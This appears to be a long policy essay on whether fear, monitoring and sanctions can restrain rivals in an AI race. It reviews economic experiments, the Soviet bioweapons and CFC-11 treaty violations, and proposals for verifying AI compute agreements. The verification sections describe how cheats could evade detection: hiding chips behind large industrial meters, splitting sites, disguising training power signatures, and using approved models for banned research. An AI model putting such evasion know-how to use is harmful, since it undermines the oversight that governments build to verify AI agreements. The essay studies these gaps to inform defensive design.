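The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's first experiment understood the danger and still didn't buy enough chips. When asked where they expected the threshold to be, they gave answers that were about right on average. People who are unsure how large a shared resource is tend to overestimate it and take too much, according to *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015), but that kind of error doesn't explain the shortfall here.

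Knowing the threshold isn't always enough either. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, had 750 people play online in groups of five over ten rounds. When a group had to give up half its money to be safe, every group that knew the threshold reached it. When groups had to give up three-quarters, only 64% of those that knew the threshold reached it, compared with 28% when it could be anywhere within a wide range. Some groups began with a lower, uncertain threshold and learned halfway through that it was higher and almost exactly where it was. They gave more after this warning, but only 36% reached the new average threshold, not significantly more than the 28%.

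### Which kind of uncertainty a yearly risk resembles

A small yearly risk resembles an unknown threshold. A government that ends a programme adding 0.2% a year to the risk is much like a student buying one chip, because it makes the full sacrifice but only slightly lowers the chance of disaster.

In one respect, a yearly risk is harder to coordinate against than a threshold. In the chip game, players could aim for 200 chips, the number that made everybody safe. With a yearly risk, each defector that stops removes about as much danger as the last, and the danger disappears only when all of them have stopped. Better science might narrow the range of a climate threshold until countries can coordinate on it, but learning that a technology's risk is exactly 0.2% a year would not give them a similar target.

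A greater danger could help in one way, because Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line moves outward as the loss grows. If each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15, buying enough chips to be safe would be an equilibrium even with a threshold between 100 and 200. A terrible enough disaster can therefore make up for each actor's small effect on its probability. But the ten groups in the earlier example stood to lose all their future income, and at 0.2% per defector even that wasn't enough.

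Uncertainty about the threshold discouraged cheap precautions less than expensive ones. More than a third of the students who didn't know the threshold bought exactly ten chips, the number available at the low price, although pure self-interest would have led them to buy none. A coalition might similarly get members to accept safety measures that demand little of them, even if it can't get them to give up the technology.

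### When the players create the danger

In the chip game, disaster is the default and people pay to prevent it. Defectors with a risky technology create the danger by pursuing a gain, so their case is closer to overfishing. Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources*, let people draw repeatedly on a shared resource that they knew might be destroyed. *Communication in a Common Pool Resource Environment with Probalistic Destruction* (1996) explains that the chance of destruction rose in proportion to the total they took.

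Where self-interested play would carry a significant risk, the players destroyed the resource every time, usually quickly. In another version, they could take a limited amount without risk. Staying within the limit was an equilibrium and would have earned them nearly as much as possible, but they didn't settle on that either. These results are some of the best evidence for pessimism, because the danger was fairly large, shared, repeated and self-inflicted.

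*Externalities in appropriation* (Blanco, Haller and Walker, 2014) may help explain why. In its experiment, 111 students decided how many tokens to take, up to 25 each, from a fund of 100 shared by four people. A token was worth 1 to whoever took it, or 0.5 to each of the four if it stayed in the fund. Each token taken also added one percentage point to the chance that the fund would lose 10%, 50% or 90% of its remaining value, depending on the version of the experiment.

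When the possible loss was 90%, a player's net gain from taking one more token was 0.05 + 0.009 × (total taken by the group). If the group took 20 tokens, the gain was 0.23, compared with 0.5 when there was no danger. If it took 80, the gain was 0.77, because a token left in the fund would probably lose most of its value. Players gained by taking in either case, but a greater danger made taking less tempting for those who expected the group to take little and more tempting for those who expected it to take a lot.

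The students' choices followed this pattern. On average they cooperated more when the possible loss was larger, but those who were pessimistic about the others cooperated less. A coalition that publicises the danger may therefore do harm unless it also gives people reason to expect each other to show restraint.

### A race between AI developers

None of these games has a prize for coming first. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people online to play companies in a technological race. In each round, choosing safe development moved a player forward 1 step, and choosing unsafe development moved them 1.5. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split it. Unsafe moves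 also paid a little more each round.

Only a player who won or tied risked losing everything earned in the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version) multiplied by the share of the player's moves that had been unsafe. In the 90% version, a player who was unsafe half the time had a 45% chance of losing it all.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the 338 people in the main analysis chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both maximum risk levels, 60% and 90%. Their attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict who played unsafe. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at the higher risk and that attitudes to risk would help to explain unsafe play.

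At 10%, they chose it 64% of the time. The difference is weak evidence that danger makes people more careful, because it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for nationality and other personal characteristics. The 10% version drew on a different mix of people, with 69% from South Africa compared with 23% in the 60% version. The researchers also added the 10% version later, after seeing how people behaved in the first two.

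The rules may partly explain why raising the maximum risk made so little difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who makes one unsafe move wins 110 units and, even in the 90% version, has only a 10% chance of losing them, so it can expect about 99. The maximum risk matters much less to a player who needs only a narrow lead, though the rival can make the same calculation.

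Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had played unsafe. The ratio was only 1.3, just short of statistical significance, in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which accounts for differences between pairs. So part of the apparent imitation may come from some pairs being more reckless than others from the start.

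The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, but this was significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. When a player had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play, if anything. A trailing player also had a good reason to gamble that was unrelated to fear, because it couldn't suffer the setback unless it caught up.

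In the experiment, the danger was private, so a reckless winner ruined only itself. In the model by Han and colleagues described earlier, private danger restrains people better than shared danger, so it is a bad sign that players took so many risks even then. But the experiment leaves out the fear of a shared disaster, which restrains Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

### How each view fares

The view that fear is enough is well supported when the danger is large, people know what they must do to avoid it, and they can talk to each other. It has little support when each person's restraint reduces the probability only slightly. Walker and Gardner's results favour the pessimists, though their players drew from a common resource rather than competing to finish first.

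The results for conditional restraint are mixed. People do seem to respond to what their rivals do, as conditional restraint requires. But players in the AI race still chose unsafe development more than half the time, even though they saw every move their opponent made as soon as the round ended, which is better monitoring than any treaty could provide. Monitoring doesn't help much when it shows that a rival is speeding up.

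Barrett and Dannenberg argue that their results support benefits that only members receive. They suggest that trade restrictions, like those in the ozone treaty, might turn the problem into one of coordination if fear can't. Their experiments didn't include trade restrictions, so this part of their argument rests on theory and history.

Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment also gives some support to the view that only a central authority can enforce caution. When the threshold was known, two of the 200 players bought far fewer chips than they had pledged, and each caused their group of ten to fail. So 1% of players caused 10% of groups to fail, even though nearly everyone else kept their word.

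### From students to states

Experiments with students and online players provide only limited evidence about states and firms. The players' decisions show how readily people trust each other and whether they respond to incentives. But the players are usually anonymous, play once for a few euros or pounds, and answer to nobody. A head of government has advisers, intelligence reports and years of dealings with the same rivals, but also voters or generals who may punish restraint. The head of a company might be replaced for slowing down.

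Some of these differences make real cooperation easier, since states can negotiate for months and draw up detailed agreements. Others make it harder, because the experimenters told players the odds, whereas governments and companies disagree about the risk of advanced AI. Barrett and Dannenberg's students also had five practice rounds, which are impossible when failure could mean extinction. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that it is extremely difficult to match the numbers in such a game to those countries face. The direction of an effect is therefore more informative than a success rate such as 64% or 28%.

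### An experiment that would decide more

A better test would combine a small, shared danger that recurs every round with a prize for getting ahead. Ten players could represent the ten groups described earlier. As before, each defector would gain 10% and add 0.2 percentage points to the risk of disaster in each round. The game would have a 5% chance of ending normally after each round, to represent the groups' discount rate. If all ten defected, about 29% of games would end in disaster.

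Other players would play the same game with a 1% risk per defector. If people held back at 1% but defected at 0.2%, that would support the view that fear restrains rivals when the danger is large, and show that it stops working somewhere between those levels. If they defected just as often at both levels, the pessimists would have a stronger case. Widespread restraint at 0.2% would be the most encouraging result for a cautious coalition, since on the arithmetic alone every player gains by defecting.

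The experimenters could also make the danger private in some groups and hide defections for several rounds in others. Paying some players according to their earnings and others according to their rank would show whether people break a coalition to become richer or to beat the other players. The games would need to be long enough to show whether players stop believing in the danger after twenty safe rounds.

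## Can a hidden programme be found in time?

Governments have sometimes needed years to discover that another country was breaking an agreement, and more time to get it to stop, whereas the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment saw every move immediately. A coalition that relies on conditional restraint must find and answer a violation within the response window. Two treaty violations, one involving biological weapons and the other a banned gas, show how much these delays can differ.

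### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, had a veto.

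The Soviet government expanded its weapons programme at about the time it joined the treaty. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines, as cover for much of the work. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later estimated that about 60,000 people worked in the whole programme at its height.

Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the United States was cheating too. The historian Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by having double agents falsely report that the United States was secretly continuing the programme President Nixon had ended in 1969. If he is right, the deception gave the Soviet Union another reason to break the treaty.

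In 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. When they asked the Soviet government in 1980, it blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, and no inspector had the right to visit the site.

Firm evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. By then the programme had been breaking the treaty for more than 14 years. Even if its staff averaged only half of Alibek's figure, they had done over 400,000 person-years of work before a senior insider told a foreign government. Proposals for monitoring AI rely partly on whistleblowers, who may be just as rare in a state that punishes people for talking.

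British and American leaders raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990, partly to avoid upsetting other arms talks. In January 1991 their experts visited four sites, but their hosts concealed much of the work. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the programme existed and banned it by decree in April 1992, two and a half years after the defection. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit each other's sites, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s before foreign inspectors entered Russia's military laboratories. The American government still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

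Britain and the United States neither used force nor restarted their own biological weapons programmes. They could tolerate discovering the violation late because they had nuclear weapons and the Soviet programme gave Moscow no decisive advantage over them. A coalition would have much less time to discover a violation if a one-year lead could decide the contest.

### The banned gas CFC-11

Manufacturers once used CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol banned its production worldwide from 2010.

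Scientists can detect illegal CFC-11 without entering the country that makes it. The gas has no natural source, spreads through the whole atmosphere, and breaks down slowly, so its concentration would fall by only about 2% a year if all emissions stopped. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by a little under 1% a year, because old foam was still leaking it. After 2012 the decline slowed by about half.

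In May 2018, Montzka and colleagues estimated in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions of the gas had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, though changes in air circulation might explain up to half of the apparent rise. Air samples from Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia as the source. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam makers had admitted using CFC-11.

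In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby and colleagues (2019) used measurements from two islands that receive air from China, one South Korean and one Japanese. They used weather records to work out where each burst of CFC-11 had come from. Eastern China had released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. They could not locate the rest because few stations monitor other parts of the world closely enough.

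Chinese authorities inspected foam makers across the country and closed illegal production sites. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (2021), Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about the level of 2008–2012. Park and colleagues (2021) traced roughly 60% of the fall to eastern China, so the same kind of measurement that exposed the violation also confirmed that it had largely stopped.

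The method detects the gas only once it escapes, so illegal production may have begun before emissions rose. Montzka and colleagues estimate that 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 remained in foam and other products in 2020, and it will leak out for decades.

### Why the gas was easier to find

| | Soviet programme | CFC-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Violation begins | March 1975, when the treaty took effect | About the start of 2013 |
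| Firm evidence | October 1989 | May 2018 |
| Correction | April 1992, never fully verified | 2019 |
| From violation to discovery | 14½ years | More than 5 years |
| From discovery to correction | At least 2½ years | About a year |

Outsiders could detect illegal CFC-11 production because they could measure the gas in the atmosphere and knew how much to expect if everyone complied. The Soviet biological weapons programme was harder to detect because, except by accident, it released nothing that foreigners could pick up from a distance, and its laboratories looked much like vaccine plants.

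The two cases also differed in who broke the rules. Private firms made and used the CFC-11, apparently against their government's policy, and that government had the power to close them. In the Soviet case, the government itself broke the rules and controlled the evidence. Better measurement might have shortened the 14 years, but it would not have given anyone the authority to shut the laboratories.

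### Finding hidden computing power

Training an AI model requires chips, buildings and electricity, though it releases no telltale gas. Researchers usually measure computing power in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into tracking new chips, monitoring the chips in known data centres and finding hidden ones.

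New chips are the easiest to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three firms produce the special memory they need. Hidden sites are the hardest problem because many chips have already left the factory. The research organisation Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

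Satellites can find most large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. They conclude that if a country deliberately hides a site, nobody can rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

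*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes using the electricity grid to find smaller sites, much as scientists used the atmosphere to find CFC-11. The power entering a line should equal what its meters record plus small losses, so a larger gap suggests a hidden load. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing electricity at some 4,000 sites, by Parshall's estimate, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

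Sixteen H100 chips and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less power at night. In one sample of large buildings, only 0.8% had consumption as steady as a computing site's, so inspectors could visit those few.

A careful cheat would put the chips behind the meter of a factory or hospital that uses at least five times as much power as they do. Inspectors would then have to visit possible hosts at random. Splitting a programme among many sites makes each site harder to detect but gives inspectors more chances to find one. If the programme has 100 sites, visiting 3% of all possible hosts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, but the same chance of finding a single site requires visiting 95% of the hosts. However, few places could hide a whole programme. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could train a model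 with 10^27 arithmetic operations in two years, and that only around fifty American industrial sites use enough power to conceal them.

Many of Parshall's scenarios require about as many inspections as the 30,000 or so workplace safety inspections the United States carries out each year. But these scenarios concern private cheats in a country whose government wants to catch them, as China's did with CFC-11. A government hiding its own programme could falsify the electricity records or steer inspectors away. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check that each was policing its own territory honestly.

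The AI Futures Project has estimated how much of the world's AI computing power China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating, if it began a diversion effort a year before a deal. The 80% confidence range is 0.1% to 1.4%, as quoted by a reader in a comment on the project's post *Additional research for Plan A*. The median is about 1.5 million H100s, or 75 times what Parshall's two-year training run would need. This estimate does not account for the chance of detection after the deal begins. According to the post, team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

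### Checking what declared data centres do

Counting chips doesn't show what their owners use them for. An owner might declare that it uses a data centre to answer customers' questions while it trains a forbidden model there.

Power use can help reveal a hidden training run. During training, chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so their electricity use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. An operator can disguise this rhythm by varying the work, but in small-scale tests in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), disguises that defeated the detector required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. With that much extra computation, a hidden run would need about two to four times as many chips or as much time.

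Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of checks that could back each other up:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The three layers that depend on people need little new technology, but they may fail if those people are loyal or good at lying. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

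According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, nobody can yet verify whether data centres follow rules about what they compute, but five years of serious effort could make it possible. Devices installed outside the chips might take several months to design and deploy. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace a large share of those in use. Each country would also have to trust that the other's chips contained no secret way around the checks.

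Aarne and Petrie discuss how to build that trust in *Part III* (2025) of a series on safeguards built into hardware. They propose that inspectors oversee the factories, register the chips and take apart a random sample. If inspectors tested one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 doctored chips in a batch.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026) proposes a design for existing data centres that engineers could in principle build from parts already on the market. Devices on the network cables record everything that enters and leaves the computers. The owner keeps the records and gives inspectors only short digital fingerprints of them, which would no longer match the records if anyone altered them. Inspectors later choose records at random, and the owner has to rerun the recorded work in a sealed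 facility that reveals only agreed facts about it. An owner who cheats has to escape detection in every check.

The design is still a proposal. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that at least one of three measures would be necessary. One is to wipe the computers' memory every few minutes, so that a hidden training run keeps losing its progress. In a first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, provably wiping one rack of computers took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. The post's author knew of no prototype that met the standard for any of the three measures.

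Inspectors also have to tell cheating from malfunction. Cankaya points out that a software bug or random hardware error might cause a failed check, and that a cheat could use this as an excuse. If the inspecting country treats every fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. The Soviet government's story about contaminated meat shows how long an innocent explanation can last when nobody has the right to investigate. Cankaya proposes that both sides agree beforehand on how to investigate a suspicious result and how much the owner must disclose at each step.

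| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Satellite searches for sites above 10,000 H100s | Available now, but a well-hidden site may escape |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Devices added to existing data centres | Perhaps several months of focused work, but no adequate prototype yet |
| Verified rules on data-centre computing | About five years of serious effort |
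| New safeguards inside chips | Several years |

Until the better technology exists, governments can give inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often substitute for that technology. But inspections raise Coe and Vaynman's problem again, because an inspector inside a data centre may learn far more than whether its owner is complying.

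The equipment itself probably wouldn't cost much. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the case for Plan A, put the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

### What escapes

Small projects are the most obvious gap. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the size of Parshall's example. By the same arithmetic, about 20 H100s could exceed that limit in two years. The treaty lets owners keep groups of up to 16 H100s unregistered, which is consistent with the limit, but a cheat would need only a handful of these groups working together to exceed it.

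Algorithmic progress makes a hidden programme harder to detect, because better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer chips. Researchers can work on these methods in small experiments that no satellite or power meter would reveal. According to Parshall, efficiency now triples each year. At that rate, a dangerous model that needs 10,000 H100s today, enough for a satellite to detect, would need only 1,000 in about two years. If a treaty slowed progress to 50% a year, the same reduction would take nearly six years.

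Monitoring may also miss models that a company uses only internally, which is how a firm builds a secret lead in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Even if a company declares all its models, it might use an approved one for forbidden research. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to detect, because the model and the computers would both appear on the approved list.

### Are the delays short enough?

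In Gan's main example, inspectors need at least a 32% chance of discovering a breakout within the response window, which is 12 months at the start of a pause. If a secret AI programme took as long to find, on average, as the Soviet programme did, and the chance of discovery stayed constant from month to month, inspectors would have about a 7% chance of finding it in that window. With the average delay for CFC-11, the successful case, the chance would be 17%, which is still below the required 32%.

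Parshall's target is much better. If the rate of discovery is steady, a 95% chance of finding part of a hidden network within two years means a 78% chance within 12 months. After two years of a pause, the response window shrinks to 5.7 months, but inspectors would still have a 51% chance of finding part of the network in time. However, at Gan's illustrative price, either country would pay for less than half this rate of discovery. Parshall's figures also depend on utilities being honest.

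A treaty could go wrong by keeping the same deadline for detecting cheating throughout its life. In Gan's example, a country starts cheating a year into a pause, when it needs 8.6 months to catch up. Inspectors who found the programme after ten months would meet a one-year deadline that was adequate at the start, but the country would already be ahead.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example of two firms, a delay as long as the one for CFC-11 would be short enough only if the danger were above 8% a year.

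Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if AI were rapidly improving itself, taking several days to find a violation might be too slow, because the burst of progress could already be over. Even if it were not over, the defector might have copied its model elsewhere before others could respond.

Governments would therefore need to build the monitoring well before they relied on it. In Gan's main example the agreement lasts less than 19 months, so a system that took five years to develop would come too late if work began on the day of the pause. The two countries would then have to begin with satellites, chip records, interviews and inspectors inside the data centres, and the pause would have to start early enough that a lead of several months would not be decisive.

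## Can members punish defectors without a central authority?

When inspectors find a hidden programme, someone still has to respond. Refusing to trade with the defector or withholding chips harms the members who do it, while everyone benefits if the defector stops. Each member is therefore tempted to leave the punishing to others. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem, to distinguish it from the first-order problem of actors skipping the precaution itself.

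In the earlier example of ten groups, stopping a lone defector that adds 0.2% to the yearly risk is worth about a year's income to each of the other nine. If effective sanctions cost two years' income in total, the nine could split the cost, each pay less than three months' income, and still gain. But no group would pay the whole cost alone, and each would rather let the other eight pay. If the total cost were half a year's income, any one group would gain by acting alone. Sanctions are easier to organise when they are cheap, or when one member has enough at stake to impose them by itself.

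### Talk, fines and both

People will pay to punish others even in a game with a known end, where selfish players never would. Punishing gains a selfish player nothing in the last round, and the same reasoning then applies to every earlier round. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had groups of eight divide tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource whose return per token fell as the group put more in. A group earned the most by putting 36 tokens into the resource, but a group of self-interested players would put in 64.

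Some groups could talk before each round, and in others a player could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine someone 10 to 80 cents. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, gives the results for players with 25 tokens a round, who had the most scope for overuse:

| What players could do | Share of the maximum earned | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | – |
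| Fine each other | 39% | No gain left |
| Talk before every round | 62% | – |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 69% |
| Agree on a plan and choose their own fines | 93% | 90% |

Fines alone achieved little because players spent so much on them. A few players who had been fined also took revenge on light users of the resource, whom they suspected of fining them. Talking worked better, although nothing enforced the players' promises and they broke 13% of them.

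Six groups were offered the chance to choose their own fines. The four that did so had the best results, and their players broke the agreement only 4% of the time. The other two groups earned 56% of the maximum, and their players defected 42% of the time. The four successful groups may simply have been more cooperative from the start.

Later work also suggests that talk matters more than fines. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes an experiment with more realistic costs and benefits. Informal agreements increased cooperation, but fines didn't, whether or not players could make such agreements. In *Covenants before the swords*, Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair (2020) studied groups whose members benefited unequally from cooperating. Talk helped most groups agree on who should contribute what, and the threat of punishment discouraged players from breaking the agreement.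 But most agreements aimed for equality, even though this conflicted with getting the most for the group. That could be a problem for a coalition whose members fear a disaster to different degrees, since Heijnen and Dam found that the least exposed countries would join only if they contributed less.

### Punishing without a future

Ostrom's players stayed in the same groups, so they could hope to gain later from punishing someone now. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people would punish without that hope. They put 112 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round. Every token a student put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so a contribution made the group as a whole better off but the contributor worse off.

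In half the rounds, students saw what the others had given and could then assign them punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. The first point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. Some students stayed in one group for ten rounds, while others joined a new group every round.

| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
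|---|---|---|
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Students punished free riders even in the last round and in extra sessions where they knew they would never meet the same person twice. In a separate questionnaire, people rated their anger at a free rider in a generous group at 5.7 out of 7 on average. Fehr and Gächter think this anger makes the threat of punishment believable. Anger might influence a trade ministry less, because it has months to consider what sanctions would cost.

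In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that couldn't. Groups with stable membership came out ahead from the fourth round, and groups with changing membership only from the ninth. By the last round, they earned about 20% and 10% more, respectively. Players had to see real punishments before the threat could deter defection with little loss of earnings, so a new coalition should expect to lose the most in its first few disputes.

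### When people punish the cooperators

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 people in 16 cities. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18.0 tokens out of 20 in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. In some cities players punished generous contributors about as much as free riders, and in some this cancelled out the benefit of punishment. Punishment of generous contributors was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of things like tax evasion.

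Fehr and Gächter also saw a little punishment of cooperators, and suggest that the players responsible may have been taking revenge or trying to get ahead of the others. In a coalition, a penalised government might similarly retaliate against the members that pushed hardest for sanctions. Fehr and a co-author later found that punishment of cooperators almost disappeared when judges decided on the sanctions. This is an argument for taking the decision away from individual members.

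### Moving to the group that punishes

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 people play 30 rounds in populations of 12. Before each round, each person chose between a group whose members could reward and fine each other and a group whose members could do neither. About a third chose the sanctioning group at first. By the end, more than 90% were in it and contributing nearly everything they had, while contributions in the other group had collapsed.

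*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven laboratories. The original result held up in five laboratories and was weaker in the other two.

Nobody had to force people to accept sanctions, which is encouraging for a coalition without a central authority. But people who stayed out benefited only from each other's contributions, so they became poorer and had a reason to join. A lone defector from a safety coalition does better than the members (21.2 against 19.0 in the ten-group example), so members would move out instead.

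### Individual punishers and a common fund

Anger may explain why people punish once, but not why punishers aren't gradually replaced by people who cooperate and never punish. *Social Learning Promotes Institutions for Governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva, Traulsen and Hauert, 2010) compares two ways of organising punishment in a model where players copy whoever earns more. Individual punishers pay only when they meet a free rider. Members of a common fund pay before the game starts, as taxpayers pay for a police force, and the fund then fines free riders.

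When everybody cooperates, members who would individually punish free riders look the same and earn the same as cooperators who wouldn't, because there is no one to punish. Non-punishers can therefore become common by chance, leaving too few punishers when a free rider eventually appears. If members instead pay into a common fund for punishment, anyone who hasn't paid is visible even when there is no free riding, so the fund can fine non-payers as well as free riders.

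The fund does better than individual punishers if it fines non-payers. Without those fines, individual punishers do better, because the fund's members keep paying while others get the protection for free. To keep the arrangement stable, members have to pay every round, even when nobody needs punishing.

A safety coalition could apply this by making members pay for inspections and set aside money to compensate those that lose trade through sanctions. If a member stopped paying, the others would learn that it might be unwilling to act against a defector, perhaps years before a defection occurred. However, cooperation in the model can restart after a collapse because players can sit the game out for a small, safe income, whereas nobody can opt out of a shared catastrophe.

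### Many local institutions or one global one

Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013), in *A Bottom-up Institutional Approach to Cooperative Governance of Risky Commons*, added punishment to the collective-risk game that Santos and Pacheco had modelled earlier. Some players pay towards an institution that fines free riders. A global institution can operate only if enough players across the whole population pay, while a local one needs enough payers only within its own group. They found that local institutions led to widespread cooperation, especially when players thought the risk was low, and that a global one made little difference at best.

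Local institutions have an advantage over a global one when support is scarce. Suppose an institution needs a quarter of the people it covers to pay, and 20 people in a population of 100 are willing. A global institution needs 25, so it never starts. If the population forms random groups of four, each group needs only one willing payer, and about 59% of groups will have at least one. Those groups can begin to cooperate, and others can copy them. If 30 people were willing, the global institution would start and cover everyone, while local ones would cover only about 76% of groups.

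As in Santos and Pacheco's earlier model, though, each group faces its own disaster. If all the groups shared one, the 41% without an institution would endanger the rest. Local bodies could still help if every potential defector belonged to one. A government can regulate its own laboratories, for example, and an industry association can expel a reckless company. But for some technologies the risk depends on the worst actor, and local bodies restrain that actor less reliably than they improve average behaviour.

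Ostrom spent decades studying local institutions and didn't think they could do everything. She favoured polycentric governance, in which many decision-making bodies overlap. Local groups would find rules that suited them, while larger bodies would settle conflicts, gather scientific knowledge, monitor the local groups and regulate global resources.

### Penalties and rewards in the AI race

In the basic model of Han and colleagues, unsafe developers work faster than safe ones. When they work 1.5 times as fast, unsafe behaviour spreads at risks between 33% and 78%, even though all developers would earn more if they were all safe. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets safe developers slow down an unsafe rival, though doing so also slows them down. Safe developers might do this by refusing to collaborate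 with the rival or by reporting its conduct to the authorities or the media.

A harsh sanction can work even if it hurts the punisher as much as the defector. If it stops both developers, the unsafe one no longer wins the prize, and punishers have the advantage over unsafe developers at any risk above 33%. But the second-order problem returns, because safe developers that never punish can replace the punishers, and unsafe developers can then replace those safe developers.

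Safe developers could instead speed each other up, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. If helpers each give up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to a safe partner's, they have the advantage over unsafe developers at any risk above about 44%. For safe developers that give no help, the threshold is 78%. Safe developers that accept help without giving any do better than helpers, so helpers never become common, but their presence still makes it easier for safe development to replace unsafe development. Han and colleagues find that penalties reduce unsafe behaviour under a wider range of conditions than rewards do.

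Penalties can also do harm. At risks below 33%, developers in the model earn more if they all skip the precautions, but cheap and effective penalties prevent this. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards don't cause it in their model, so the researchers recommend rewards while the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

### Promises that developers may refuse to make

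Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, tried to get the benefits of penalties without the harm. Before a race, each developer can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both sides agree. Only a developer that breaks the commitment can be punished, so one that refuses to commit can be unsafe without penalty.

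The payoffs explain why this works. At a risk of 60%, two developers that keep a commitment earn 0.5 each, in the same units as before. If a rival refuses to sign, the developer that offered to commit races as well, and both earn 0.3. Refusing brings no advantage over a willing signer, and willing signers do better when they meet each other. At a risk of 20%, two unsafe developers earn 0.6 each, so refusing is the better choice. Developers in the model thus tend to choose whichever of safety and speed is better for them, without a regulator having to know the risk.

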